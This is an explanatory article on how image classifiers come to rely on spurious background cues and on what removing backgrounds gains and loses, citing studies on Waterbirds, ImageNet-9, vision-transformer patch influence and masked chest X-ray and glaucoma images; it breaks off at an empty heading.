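# Removing Image Backgrounds to Make Classifiers Robust, and the Useful Context This Can Discard

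## Objects, backgrounds and misleading cues in image classification

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of adjustable numbers. A developer collects labeled pictures, and a training procedure changes those numbers step by step until the network's outputs agree with the labels. Nobody specifies which part of the picture the label describes. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, green pixels predict "cow" about as well as horns and hooves do, so the network will learn to use the green pixels too.

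Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 when the setting was an Alpine pasture, but for cows on a beach its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". One remedy is to remove the background so that the network can use only the animal itself, but this also discards any real information the background held about the animal.

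The *foreground* consists of the pixels of the object or organ that the label is about, such as the cow, or the lungs on a chest X-ray. The *background* is all the other pixels. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, write the split with a mask *m*, a grid of the same size as the image *x* that holds a 1 at every foreground pixel and a 0 elsewhere:

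foreground = *x* ⊙ *m*
background = *x* ⊙ (1 − *m*)

The sign ⊙ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel, so a pixel multiplied by 0 turns black.

*Context* is background information that is relevant to the label, whether or not it stays reliable. For example, open sea behind a distant bird makes the bird more likely to be a gull than a woodpecker. A *spurious cue* is a feature, such as grass for cows, that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it where the model is used. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, such as labelling an image "cow" because it is green, and it works only while the cue predicts the label.

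### The Waterbirds dataset

To study this failure in a controlled setting, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching scene and 5% on the other, so the four combinations of bird class and background differ greatly in size.

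| Group | Training images | Share | Right under a scene-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1,057 |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 4,555 |

The last column is for a rule that ignores the bird and labels every picture with a water scene "waterbird" and every picture with a land scene "landbird". It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures right, or 95.0%. Labeling every picture "landbird" would get 76.8% right, so the background is quite informative. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and background where it does worst. The scene-only rule's worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it mislabels all 240 pictures whose background doesn't match the bird.

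Standard training does little to discourage such a rule. The usual objective, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, is the average loss over all training pictures, where the loss measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label. An average over pictures is also an average over groups, weighted by their size:

average loss = 0.730 × (landbirds on land) + 0.038 × (landbirds on water) + 0.012 × (waterbirds on land) + 0.220 × (waterbirds on water)

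A model could misclassify all 56 waterbirds on land and lose only 1.2 points of accuracy. The formula has no separate term for the background. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a network trained this way will rely on a background attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the object.

### Why the scene is easier to learn than the bird

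Roder and Schweighofer point out that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often fill most of the picture. In Waterbirds, colour and texture are mostly enough to tell the two kinds of water background from the two kinds of forest. Classifying the birds themselves is much harder, because it requires separating some seventeen kinds of seabird and waterfowl from all the other birds, in any pose.

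*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) gave deep neural networks several cues that predicted the label equally well, and the networks relied on simple ones such as colour over complex ones such as orientation. The proposed explanation is that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. According to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the most common loss function also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works.

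Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this preference into a formula. They model a trained network as the shortest possible description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly:

total cost = *L* + *N* × *D*

Here *L* is the length of the rule in bits, *N* the number of training pictures, and *D* the average number of extra bits per picture that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A rule about birds has a larger *L* and a smaller *D* than a rule about scenes. It becomes the cheaper of the two once

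*N* > (*L* of bird rule − *L* of scene rule) / (*D* of scene rule − *D* of bird rule).

Suppose the bird alone determines the label in Waterbirds. Going by the dataset's counts, a rule that uses only the scene, with the best available probabilities for its two answers, then needs about 0.24 extra bits per picture to encode the labels, or roughly 1,170 bits over the whole training set. The bird rule gives a shorter total description only if the rule itself takes less than 1,170 bits more to describe than the scene rule, which is a small margin for a rule that must tell puffins from woodpeckers. Ten times as many pictures in the same proportions would make the margin ten times as large. Networks have usually trained on other photographs already and start with part of the bird rule in place, so the figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict what a particular network will learn.

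Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, which are quite different from photographs, and found that networks moved from one cue to the next much as the formula implies. But with enough data, a network can move past the robust rule and start using complicated traces of where each picture came from, because those traces slightly improve accuracy on the training sources.

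More data also helps only if it includes exceptions. If every landbird is on land and every waterbird on water, the scene rule makes no mistakes, its *D* is zero, and no number of pictures will make the longer rule preferable. Roder and Schweighofer tested this by training a standard network on all of Waterbirds and then again without the 240 exceptional pictures. Worst-group accuracy on the test set fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Geirhos and colleagues similarly observe that large, varied datasets still carry systematic biases, since grazing cows do stand on grass.

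A standard network trained by Sagawa and colleagues came close to the scene-only rule after one pass through the training pictures, scoring 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group. After 300 passes it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. By then it classified practically every training picture correctly, including those in the rare groups, so much of what it had learned about the exceptions was probably memorization of those particular pictures.

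### Tests that expose a shortcut

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. In Waterbirds the shift is a change of proportions: the test set puts half of each class on land and half on water. The scene-only rule drops from 95% to 50% on those pictures, although each bird and each scene is of a familiar kind. Average accuracy therefore means little until one knows which mixture it averages over. (Sagawa and colleagues weight their test groups by the training proportions, which is why their averages stay above 90% while the worst group fails.)

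An *internal test* uses held-out data from the training sources, and an *external test* uses data from other sources. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and passed the internal test, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. A network could pass the internal test using shape, position or the number of white pixels, so passing does not show which of the three it uses.

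Beery and colleagues measured the same gap in outdoor pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Each location therefore has its own nearly constant background. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. The classifier mislabeled 19.06% of the pictures from the familiar locations and 41.04% of those from the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so the change in scenery and lighting is the likelier cause.

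Medical studies usually report a different measure, the *AUC*, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If waterbirds are the positive cases, the scene-only rule scores water as 1 and land as 0, and ties count as half, then the rule's AUC is 0.95 in the training proportions and 0.5 in the balanced test set. A model can therefore have a high AUC on an internal test and still rely on a shortcut.

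### Deciding in advance what the model receives

Before deep learning, developers wrote code to turn raw data into a short list of quantities for the model to use, a process called *feature engineering*. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe it as slow and error-prone, but note that it made developers state explicitly which aspects of the data they thought relevant. Deep networks extract their own features from raw pixels, so developers no longer do this work or state those assumptions in the process.

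Removing part of the input reintroduces some feature engineering, because a person decides before training that the classifier should not use certain pixels. *Masking* overwrites those pixels, usually with black. It needs a *segmentation*, a labelling of each pixel as foreground or background, which a person can draw or a second model can predict. *Cropping* cuts the image to a rectangle around the foreground, which leaves some background in the corners. In medical images, the part to keep is often the *region of interest*, where clinicians look for the disease, such as the lung fields on a chest X-ray.

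The aim is *invariance*, which means that a model's output does not change when a given part of the input changes. A classifier is invariant to the background if a woodpecker gets the same score in front of a forest and in front of a lake. Masking guarantees this when the outline is held fixed, because the two pictures become identical. Whether invariance is useful depends on what the classifier ignores. Geirhos and colleagues consider it a benefit when a classifier ignores an object's position in the frame, and a fault when it ignores nearly everything a person would look at.

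Other remedies leave the images unchanged. A developer can collect more photographs of waterbirds on land until the scene no longer predicts the class, though such pictures can be expensive or impossible to get. A developer can also change the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group, so that the 56 waterbirds on land count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever the waterbirds have the highest loss. Their method requires a group label for every training picture. Removing backgrounds requires neither rare pictures nor group labels, but it means finding the foreground in every picture, during both training and use. Roder and Schweighofer cite that burden as their reason for training on swapped backgrounds instead.

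Removing the background also depends on a judgement that it is irrelevant, and Waterbirds is built on the same judgement. Bell and Wang object to treating this judgement as a fact about images. One ImageNet photograph labelled "tench" shows an angler posing with his catch, and only the fish counts as relevant because the permitted labels include "tench" but not "angler". They also found that only 12 of 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations used "spurious" in its statistical sense, meaning a correlation without direct causation. The most common test, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation carries over to new data. A correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense can still pass this test. For example, the brightness of the night and the height of the tide both follow the moon, so a bright night is a useful predictor of the tide even though neither causes the other.

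The same holds for birds on water. A model trained on one set of Waterbirds pictures could face test images with different proportions, including birds so distant that their shape fits either class equally well. If the test images keep the training proportions, a water scene multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19 (95% against 5%) for such a bird, and a model that ignores the scene loses that information. In the balanced test set, the factor is 1, so ignoring the scene loses nothing. If the proportions were reversed, the old factor of 19 would favor the wrong class, and deleting the scene would prevent many errors.

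A region removed from an image may have been only misleading, or it may also have been informative. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a metal marker that reveals which hospital took an X-ray. Deleting that marker seems clearly justified. Ordinary scenery is harder to dismiss, because Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found in *Noise or Signal* that standard classifiers needed the background to get about 35% of the test photographs right.

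## Measuring how much a classifier takes from the background

Two basic tests can show how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from the background. The first keeps the object and changes the background, and the second erases the object and keeps the background. A classifier that relies only on the object should give the same answers as before in the first test and do no better than guessing in the second.

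Experimenters can run the erasure test in two ways. They can test a trained classifier on pictures with the objects erased, which measures how much that classifier uses the background. They can also train a new classifier on such pictures, which measures how much a model can learn from backgrounds alone. A high score for the new classifier does not show that a classifier trained on whole pictures uses the same information.

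### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao and colleagues built the dataset for both tests, ImageNet-9, from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They merged 370 of those classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. They then used an algorithm to estimate each object's outline, and made seven altered versions of the dataset.

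The table gives accuracies for networks of one design, ResNet-50. The fourth column is for a network trained on the unaltered pictures, and the last column is for networks trained on pictures altered in the same way as the test pictures.

| Version | Object | Background | Trained on unaltered pictures | Trained on this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept | 86% | 86% |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Kept | 33% | 54% |
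| Only-BG-T | Covered with copies of the background | Kept | 41% | 50% |
| No-FG | Black along its outline | Kept | 42% | 71% |
| Only-FG | Kept | Black | 63% | 84% |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From another picture of the same class | 74% | 74% |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From a picture of a random class | 54% | 72% |
| Mixed-Next | Kept | From the next class in the list | 49% | 78% |

The network trained on unaltered pictures still classified 33% to 42% of pictures correctly with the object removed. A small part of this accuracy comes from the hole left behind, since its size reveals the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black had never seen a background, yet it scored about 23% on the pictures with a rectangle erased. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified ordinary photographs with 40% to 50% accuracy.

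To measure how much a wrong background hurts, one might compare the unaltered pictures with those on random backgrounds. For the network in the fourth column, accuracy falls from 86% to 54%. But cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, and these can cause errors too. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare two sets of pasted pictures:

background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

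For this network the gap is 74% − 54% = 20 points. The network loses the other 12 of the 32 points even when the new background comes from the right class.

Xiao and colleagues measured the gap for two groups of five networks. It was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on ImageNet's pictures of the nine broad classes. ResNet-50 was in both groups, with gaps of 6.0 and 14.3. Why training on all of ImageNet helps so much is unclear. Training on finer classes shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, so the benefit does not seem to come mainly from networks having to use features of the dog itself to tell 116 breeds apart. Training on more pictures barely changed the gap, and training on random backgrounds nearly removed it.

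The 35% of pictures that needed the background are those that a network classified correctly when they were unaltered and incorrectly when the same swaps put the object on a random background. "Needed" overstates this, because a random background removes a helpful cue and adds a misleading one. The network in the table scored 63% on black backgrounds and 54% on random ones, so some of the 35% would probably still have been classified correctly if the background had only been removed. The reverse happened in only about 3% of pictures, where the original background led the network to a wrong answer that it avoided when the background changed.

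Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the network answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These figures describe what an adversary could achieve by searching through many backgrounds. With random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on the larger set of pictures was still right 76% of the time, so 87.5% is a poor guide to how often backgrounds cause errors in ordinary use.

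### Two tests that can rank networks differently

In most of the measurements, networks that extract more from the background lose less accuracy when the background changes. Among the five networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 41.5% for the weakest network to 45.7% for the strongest, while the background gap fell from 22 points to 13.

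Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same pattern in 32 networks. They covered the object with a white patch in 31,801 ImageNet pictures where it filled 5% to 70% of the frame. A small network, ResNet-18, classified 74.3% of the pictures correctly when they were unaltered and 0.9% when the object was covered. A much larger network, trained beforehand on about a billion images, scored 87.4% and 5.9%. Chance is 0.1% with 1,000 classes, so both networks were using the background. Yet the more capable networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and made the background white or textured.

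Better networks seem to extract more from every part of the picture. They learn more about the scene, but they also recognise the object well enough to classify by it more often when the two conflict. A single number for "background reliance" can therefore mislead, since the larger network would rank worse on the erasure test but better on the swap test. The swap test is more relevant to whether a classifier will fail in a new setting, because real pictures contain an object.

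### How newer models do on mismatched backgrounds

In ImageNet-9 a background either matches the object's class or does not. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, made the mismatch a matter of degree. The last layer of an image classifier holds a list of numbers, or vector, for each class, and classes that the network treats as similar have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two classes *i* and *j* is then

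distance(*i*, *j*) = 1 − cosine of the angle between their vectors.

Bersch and colleagues put ten networks on a common scale and averaged this distance over them. The average places a hen close to other birds and a holster close to weapons. They then took 260 scenes, used software to paint over the original object, and pasted in objects from 918 classes at every distance from the scene's original class. They tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 pictures.

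Accuracy fell with distance for all 35 models. It was on average 14.5 points lower for the 25 farthest classes than for the 25 nearest, and individual models lost between about 9 and 19 points. Part of this loss arose because some cutouts are harder to recognise than others. After adjusting for the position and size of the objects and for the difficulty of each background and each cutout, Bersch and colleagues still found a loss of 9.9 points.

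The trend is an average over scenes, and some scenes had the opposite effect. Natural scenes mostly made objects from distant classes harder to recognise, but scenes from human surroundings more often made them easier. The trend also depends on measuring distance as image classifiers do. When Bersch and colleagues measured it from a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings, or from a model's representation of the class names, the curves looked quite different. The steady decline is tied to visual similarity, so we can infer little from it about how odd a combination would seem to a person.

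They also ran the two simpler tests. Putting objects on a plain or noisy background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. With the object removed, six representative models still got 13.3% right on average, among 1,000 possible classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance. So a background often narrows the answer to a group of related classes even when it does not determine the class. The accuracy is higher than in Sehwag and colleagues' test, perhaps because a filled-in scene is more like a natural image than one with a white patch, though the pictures and models also differ.

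### Small objects away from the centre

Object size affects a classifier's reliance on the background more than ImageNet-9 would suggest. In ImageNet the labelled object fills about half the picture on average and usually sits near the centre. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, used software to remove the original object from each background and fill in the space. They then shrank objects to three sizes and placed them in the centre or the top right corner, on either their own background or a random one. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-Base, which scores 85.86% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and is the strongest of the five models in their main comparison. The gap in the fourth column is the difference between the second and third columns.

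| Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Random background, centre | Gap | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.82% | 67.43% | 12.39 | 60.92% |
| 9/64 | 74.42% | 50.81% | 23.61 | 46.47% |
| 1/16 | 59.62% | 20.15% | 39.47 | 14.98% |

Shrinking the object makes it harder to recognise even on its own background, since detail disappears. But the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong background also grows, and for one model it more than triples. For the other four, the drop was 17 to 27 points at the largest object size and 34 to 45 points at the smallest.

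A simple calculation shows why one should expect this. Suppose that the object and the background give independent evidence about the class, so that each multiplies the odds. A large, sharp object might favour the right class by 100 to 1, and a small one by 5 to 1. If the background favours a wrong class by 19 to 1, as a water scene does for a landbird in Waterbirds, the combined odds favour the right class by about 5 to 1 for the large object, but the wrong class by about 4 to 1 for the small one. A classifier that weighed the evidence perfectly for its training pictures would make the same errors, so the growing gap doesn't show by itself that a network gives the background too much weight.

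Fatima and colleagues then built a harder set. They pasted animals from ten classes, nearly all of them dogs, onto backgrounds such as volleyball courts and canoeing scenes. ConvNeXt-Base could often name the classes of these backgrounds even with the original object removed. When the animal filled a quarter of the picture and sat in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base scored 17.0%, compared with 79.8% in the same corner of the animals' own backgrounds. At the smallest size it scored 1.0%. Because they pasted whole rectangles, each animal kept a strip of its old background, which may have helped the models or introduced an unnatural edge.

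One of their comparisons is an exception to the rule that more accurate networks are more robust. They tested two versions of ResNet-50, one trained plainly and one trained on heavily altered pictures, for instance with images blended or random patches erased. The second version was more accurate on ordinary pictures (80.3% against 76.1%) but less accurate on the largest objects in the corner of a random background (36.4% against 46.6%). General improvements in training can leave a classifier more easily misled by backgrounds in particular arrangements.

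Training on language does not remove the problem either. In tests by Bersch and colleagues, CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, showed the same decline with distance as the other models. Fatima and colleagues tested a version of CLIP further trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on centred objects filling a quarter of the picture fell from 71.3% on their own backgrounds to 46.4% on random ones. Neither study included models that answer questions about pictures in conversation, so these results may not apply to them.

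### Finding the influential patches in a single picture

The tests so far give one number for a whole dataset. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure reliance picture by picture. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence. The version they used has 196 patches. Because the sequence can have any length, the experimenter can simply leave one patch out:

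influence of patch *k* = confidence in the correct class with all patches − confidence without patch *k*

This avoids a problem with masking. When an experimenter blacks out a region, the network may respond to the black pixels as well as to the loss of what was there. Kang and colleagues call this *missingness bias*.

Two indices compare the influence of patches inside the hand-drawn rectangle around the object with that of patches outside it. The first divides the average influence outside by the average influence inside. The second divides the influence of the most influential patch outside by that of the most influential patch inside. A value above 1 means that the outside has more influence by that measure.

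Kang and colleagues applied this to three transformers of the same design, trained by different methods. On 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly, the second index averaged 0.64 for a network trained on labels as usual, and 0.35 and 0.68 for DINO and MAE, whose initial training used no labels. On 12,458 pictures that at least one network got wrong, the averages were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84, in the same order. For those of them in which the object covered at most 40 patches, the averages were all well above 1, at 1.63, 1.47 and 1.38. These last figures fit the results on small objects, and the differences between networks show that the training method affects background reliance even when the architecture stays the same. The values vary greatly between pictures, and their standard deviations are mostly larger than the averages.

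Some of the pictures with high values had watermarks that strongly influenced the prediction, a clearly spurious cue. Other cases are harder to judge. "Space bar" had one of the highest values of any class because the rectangle contains only the space bar and the network uses the rest of the keyboard. Ping-pong balls and ice hockey pucks also scored high, since the object may fill only a single patch and the players and tables are much easier to see. Kang and colleagues therefore treat influence outside the rectangle only as a proxy for spurious reliance.

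Removing one patch at a time probably also underestimates the effect of large, uniform backgrounds. If grass covers a hundred patches, deleting one leaves ninety-nine with the same information, so the classifier's confidence hardly changes. The index works best for cues confined to a few patches, such as watermarks.

Patches also help show how backgrounds cause errors. Bersch and colleagues ran 75,000 of their composite pictures through one vision transformer and found that it sometimes gave the wrong answer even though many individual patches pointed to the correct object. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the network's top five. A rule that sometimes promoted the second choice, depending on how tightly its patches clustered, corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. They chose and tested the rule on the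 same pictures, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that some background errors arise when the network combines its evidence, after it has already detected the object.

### Erasing the region of interest in medical images

The erasure test is easier to interpret in medicine, because clinicians know where a disease should be visible. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blackened the centre of chest X-rays, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what remained. These classifiers detected COVID-19 about as well as those trained on whole images. Maguolo and Nanni concluded that the networks had learned dataset patterns unrelated to the disease, and that several published test procedures were unfair.

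The likely cause is how researchers assembled the data. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) explains that doctors around the world uploaded the COVID-19 images, while the normal and pneumonia images came from curated collections. A network could separate the classes by recognising the source of each image, and an internal test would not reveal this.

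Researchers have run similar tests on other organs. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed information from skin images step by step, including the lesion itself, and measured how well networks could still recognise melanoma. They were concerned that any bias in the two fairly small datasets that dominated the field would spread to much of the research. Hemelings and colleagues (2021) removed the optic disc from eye photographs and still obtained good results, although the disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, is where clinicians look for glaucoma. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, point out that both groups trained and tested on the same kind of image, so neither checked whether a model trained on whole images would still work with the lesion or optic disc erased.

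Sourget and colleagues therefore did the cross-tests. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a large public collection, with lung outlines that another model had drawn. The models had to detect five conditions:

- cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart
- pneumonia
- atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung
- pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall
- effusion, fluid in the same space

They trained separate models on each of five kinds of image: whole images, images with the lungs blacked out along their outline, images with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, the lungs alone, and the rectangle alone. They then tested every model on all five kinds. Blacking out the rectangle hides the shape of the lungs and much of the heart, which lies partly between the lungs and stays visible when only the lungs are blacked out.

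When training and test images had the same masking, every model did well. For effusion, the AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.93. The lowest AUC that Sourget and colleagues report for models trained without the rectangle is 0.74, for pneumonia. They also compare the image models with a baseline that is harder to beat than chance, a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. It reached 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for cardiomegaly. Age, sex and beam direction may all leave traces outside the lungs, so they could account for part of the performance without lungs. But the image models did better than this baseline, so they must have used other information as well.

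In the cross-tests, models trained on whole X-rays did better on images with the lungs erased than on images that showed only the lungs, for all five conditions. On the lung-only images, their AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were close to chance or below it. Performance recovered substantially when the whole rectangle was visible. When Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the erased area, the AUC for most conditions dropped sharply only once most of the image was black, and for pneumonia it stayed above chance until the whole image was erased.

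They also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 of the images, three for each condition and each kind of masking. In the images without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. So the models mostly used something in the erased images that a clinician would not recognise as the disease. But this was only one reader with few images, and he also found the whole images difficult, partly because nobody had told him the direction of the beam.

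The eye photographs looked much healthier at first. Sourget and colleagues used Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 images from three cameras with expert labels for glaucoma:

| Training and test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Optic disc only, along its outline | 0.78 |
| Rectangle around the disc only | 0.64 |
| Disc erased along its outline | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc erased | 0.44 |

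The disc alone gave the best result, and without it the models were close to chance, as one would hope. (The 0.44 is below chance, which suggests how noisy results are on a set this small.) But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the model trained on discs separated the two classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. It had evidently learned to treat a larger disc as a sign of glaucoma. Clinicians look at the size of the cup, a hollow within the disc, relative to the disc. Disc size also varies between populations, so a model that uses the right region can still be relying on a shortcut.

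### What erasure tests leave open

Maguolo and Nanni's result is enough to discredit a benchmark, because if a model can pass without seeing the lungs, passing is no evidence that a model can read them. The result doesn't show that models trained on whole X-rays ignore the lungs. A network trained on images with the lungs erased has to find whatever signal remains, and it may learn faint cues that a network with access to the lungs would not need. ImageNet-9 shows how large this effect can be. On pictures with the object blacked out along its outline, a network trained on such pictures scored 71%, while a network trained on whole photographs scored 42%. Most of the cues the first network learned to use were also available to the second in training, but the second used them less.

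Cross-tests like those of Sourget and colleagues avoid this problem because the model was trained on whole images. But a pair of lungs on a black background looks nothing like the training data, so a model could fail on such an image because it is unfamiliar, even if it normally relies on the lungs. Some of Sourget and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They compared the network's internal representation of each whole X-ray with its representation of the masked versions, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. Images without lungs scored 0.90, and images with only the lungs scored 0.76, the lowest of the four kinds of masking. The failure on lungs alone is therefore weaker evidence than the success without lungs, which is hard to explain by unfamiliarity.

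Even that success may not come from a shortcut. Cardiomegaly is a disease of the heart, which remains in the image when only the lungs are removed. Effusion collects around the lung, so some of the fluid may lie outside the lung outline. That fluid is real evidence of disease, and an image showing only the lungs may leave it out. Erasing the whole rectangle removes more of this real signal, so those results are more troubling. An anatomical explanation is also less plausible for pneumonia, a disease of the lung tissue, than for cardiomegaly or effusion.

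Tools that highlight the influential parts of an image only partly show how much a classifier relies on the background. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which covers regions of an image and estimates how each affects the output. In one X-ray, the model's evidence for an enlarged heart came from both the heart and a pacemaker. In images without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge with nothing of obvious medical interest. SHAP also cannot easily detect a cue spread over the whole image, such as a particular scanner's noise pattern.

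### When relying on the background is a fault

A high score on these tests does not by itself show that a model is wrong to use the background. Pacemakers, for example, are more common in people with heart disease, so they carry real information, and whether a model should use them depends on its purpose. If it sorts the X-rays of patients already in a cardiology ward, the correlation may well hold. If it is supposed to find undiagnosed enlarged hearts, the patients who matter most will usually have no pacemaker, and a model that relies on pacemakers will tend to miss them.

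Xiao and colleagues note that people also use backgrounds, especially when an object is blurred or distorted, and they call reliance on the background a nuanced question. The background gap measures how much accuracy depends on a matching background, but not how often backgrounds will fail to match where someone uses the classifier. A gap of 15 points would be a serious problem for a camera that moves from forest to desert, but would matter little for one that never moves.

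An external test, which uses images from a different source than the training data, is the more direct check. Sourget and colleagues tested their X-ray models on 22,004 images from ChestX-ray14 and their glaucoma models on 18,000 eye images. All the test images were whole, even for models trained on altered images. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training images | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Glaucoma |
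|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Region erased, outline | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Region erased, rectangle | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Region only, outline | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Region only, rectangle | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Models trained without the region of interest fell almost to chance, which suggests that most of what they had learned was specific to the original collection. Effusion is a partial exception at 0.63, perhaps because some of the fluid is visible outside the lungs. But models trained on the region alone did not do well either, and they clearly beat the models trained on whole images only for pneumothorax. They were at a disadvantage because they had to classify whole images after training on masked ones. Still, the result does not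 support the idea that training a model with a background problem on the organ alone will make it work on ordinary images from another hospital.

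## What is gained and lost when part of the input is removed

Models trained on lungs alone did poorly on whole X-rays from another collection, so it is worth stating exactly what removing the background can guarantee. Let *F* be the foreground of an image, *B* its background and *Y* the label. A classifier *g* that receives only the foreground gives the answer *g*(*F*), and its accuracy is

accuracy = Σ P(*F* = *f*, *Y* = *y*) × 1[*g*(*f*) = *y*].

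The sum runs over all foregrounds *f* and labels *y*, and the last factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The background appears nowhere in the formula. Beaches could replace pastures behind every cow and the accuracy would stay the same, as long as three conditions hold:

1. The mask is correct, so the classifier receives the whole object and nothing else.
2. The mask carries no trace of the background.
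3. The joint distribution of foreground and label, P(*F*, *Y*), is the same in use as in training.

If the first condition fails, the classifier's input depends on both *F* and *B*. A segmentation model might miss a brown bird's wing against a forest but find it over water, so changing the scene can change the classifier's prediction. The second condition can fail even when the outlines are good. If annotators at one hospital draw slightly looser outlines than annotators at another, a classifier can recognise the hospital from the shape of the black area.

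The third condition does not involve masks. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts the differences between medical datasets into five types. It treats an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly.

| Type of shift | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which anatomies occur | Age, sex, diet, genetics |
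| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Local risk factors, balance of cases and controls |
| Manifestation | How the disease alters the anatomy | The same diagnosis with different visible signs |
| Acquisition | How anatomy becomes pixels | Scanner, resolution, contrast |
| Annotation | Which label people give the same image | Grading policy, experience |

Any of these five shifts can change P(*F*, *Y*), so a classifier that sees only the organ can still lose accuracy. Removing the background helps with an acquisition shift only when the change stays outside the organ, as with a printed marker. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men but intended for ordinary hospital scanners. Because age and scanner type vary together, the model may learn that image quality predicts cancer. Blacking out everything except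 the prostate would not help, since the prostate's pixels also reveal the image quality.

### Invariance and statistical independence

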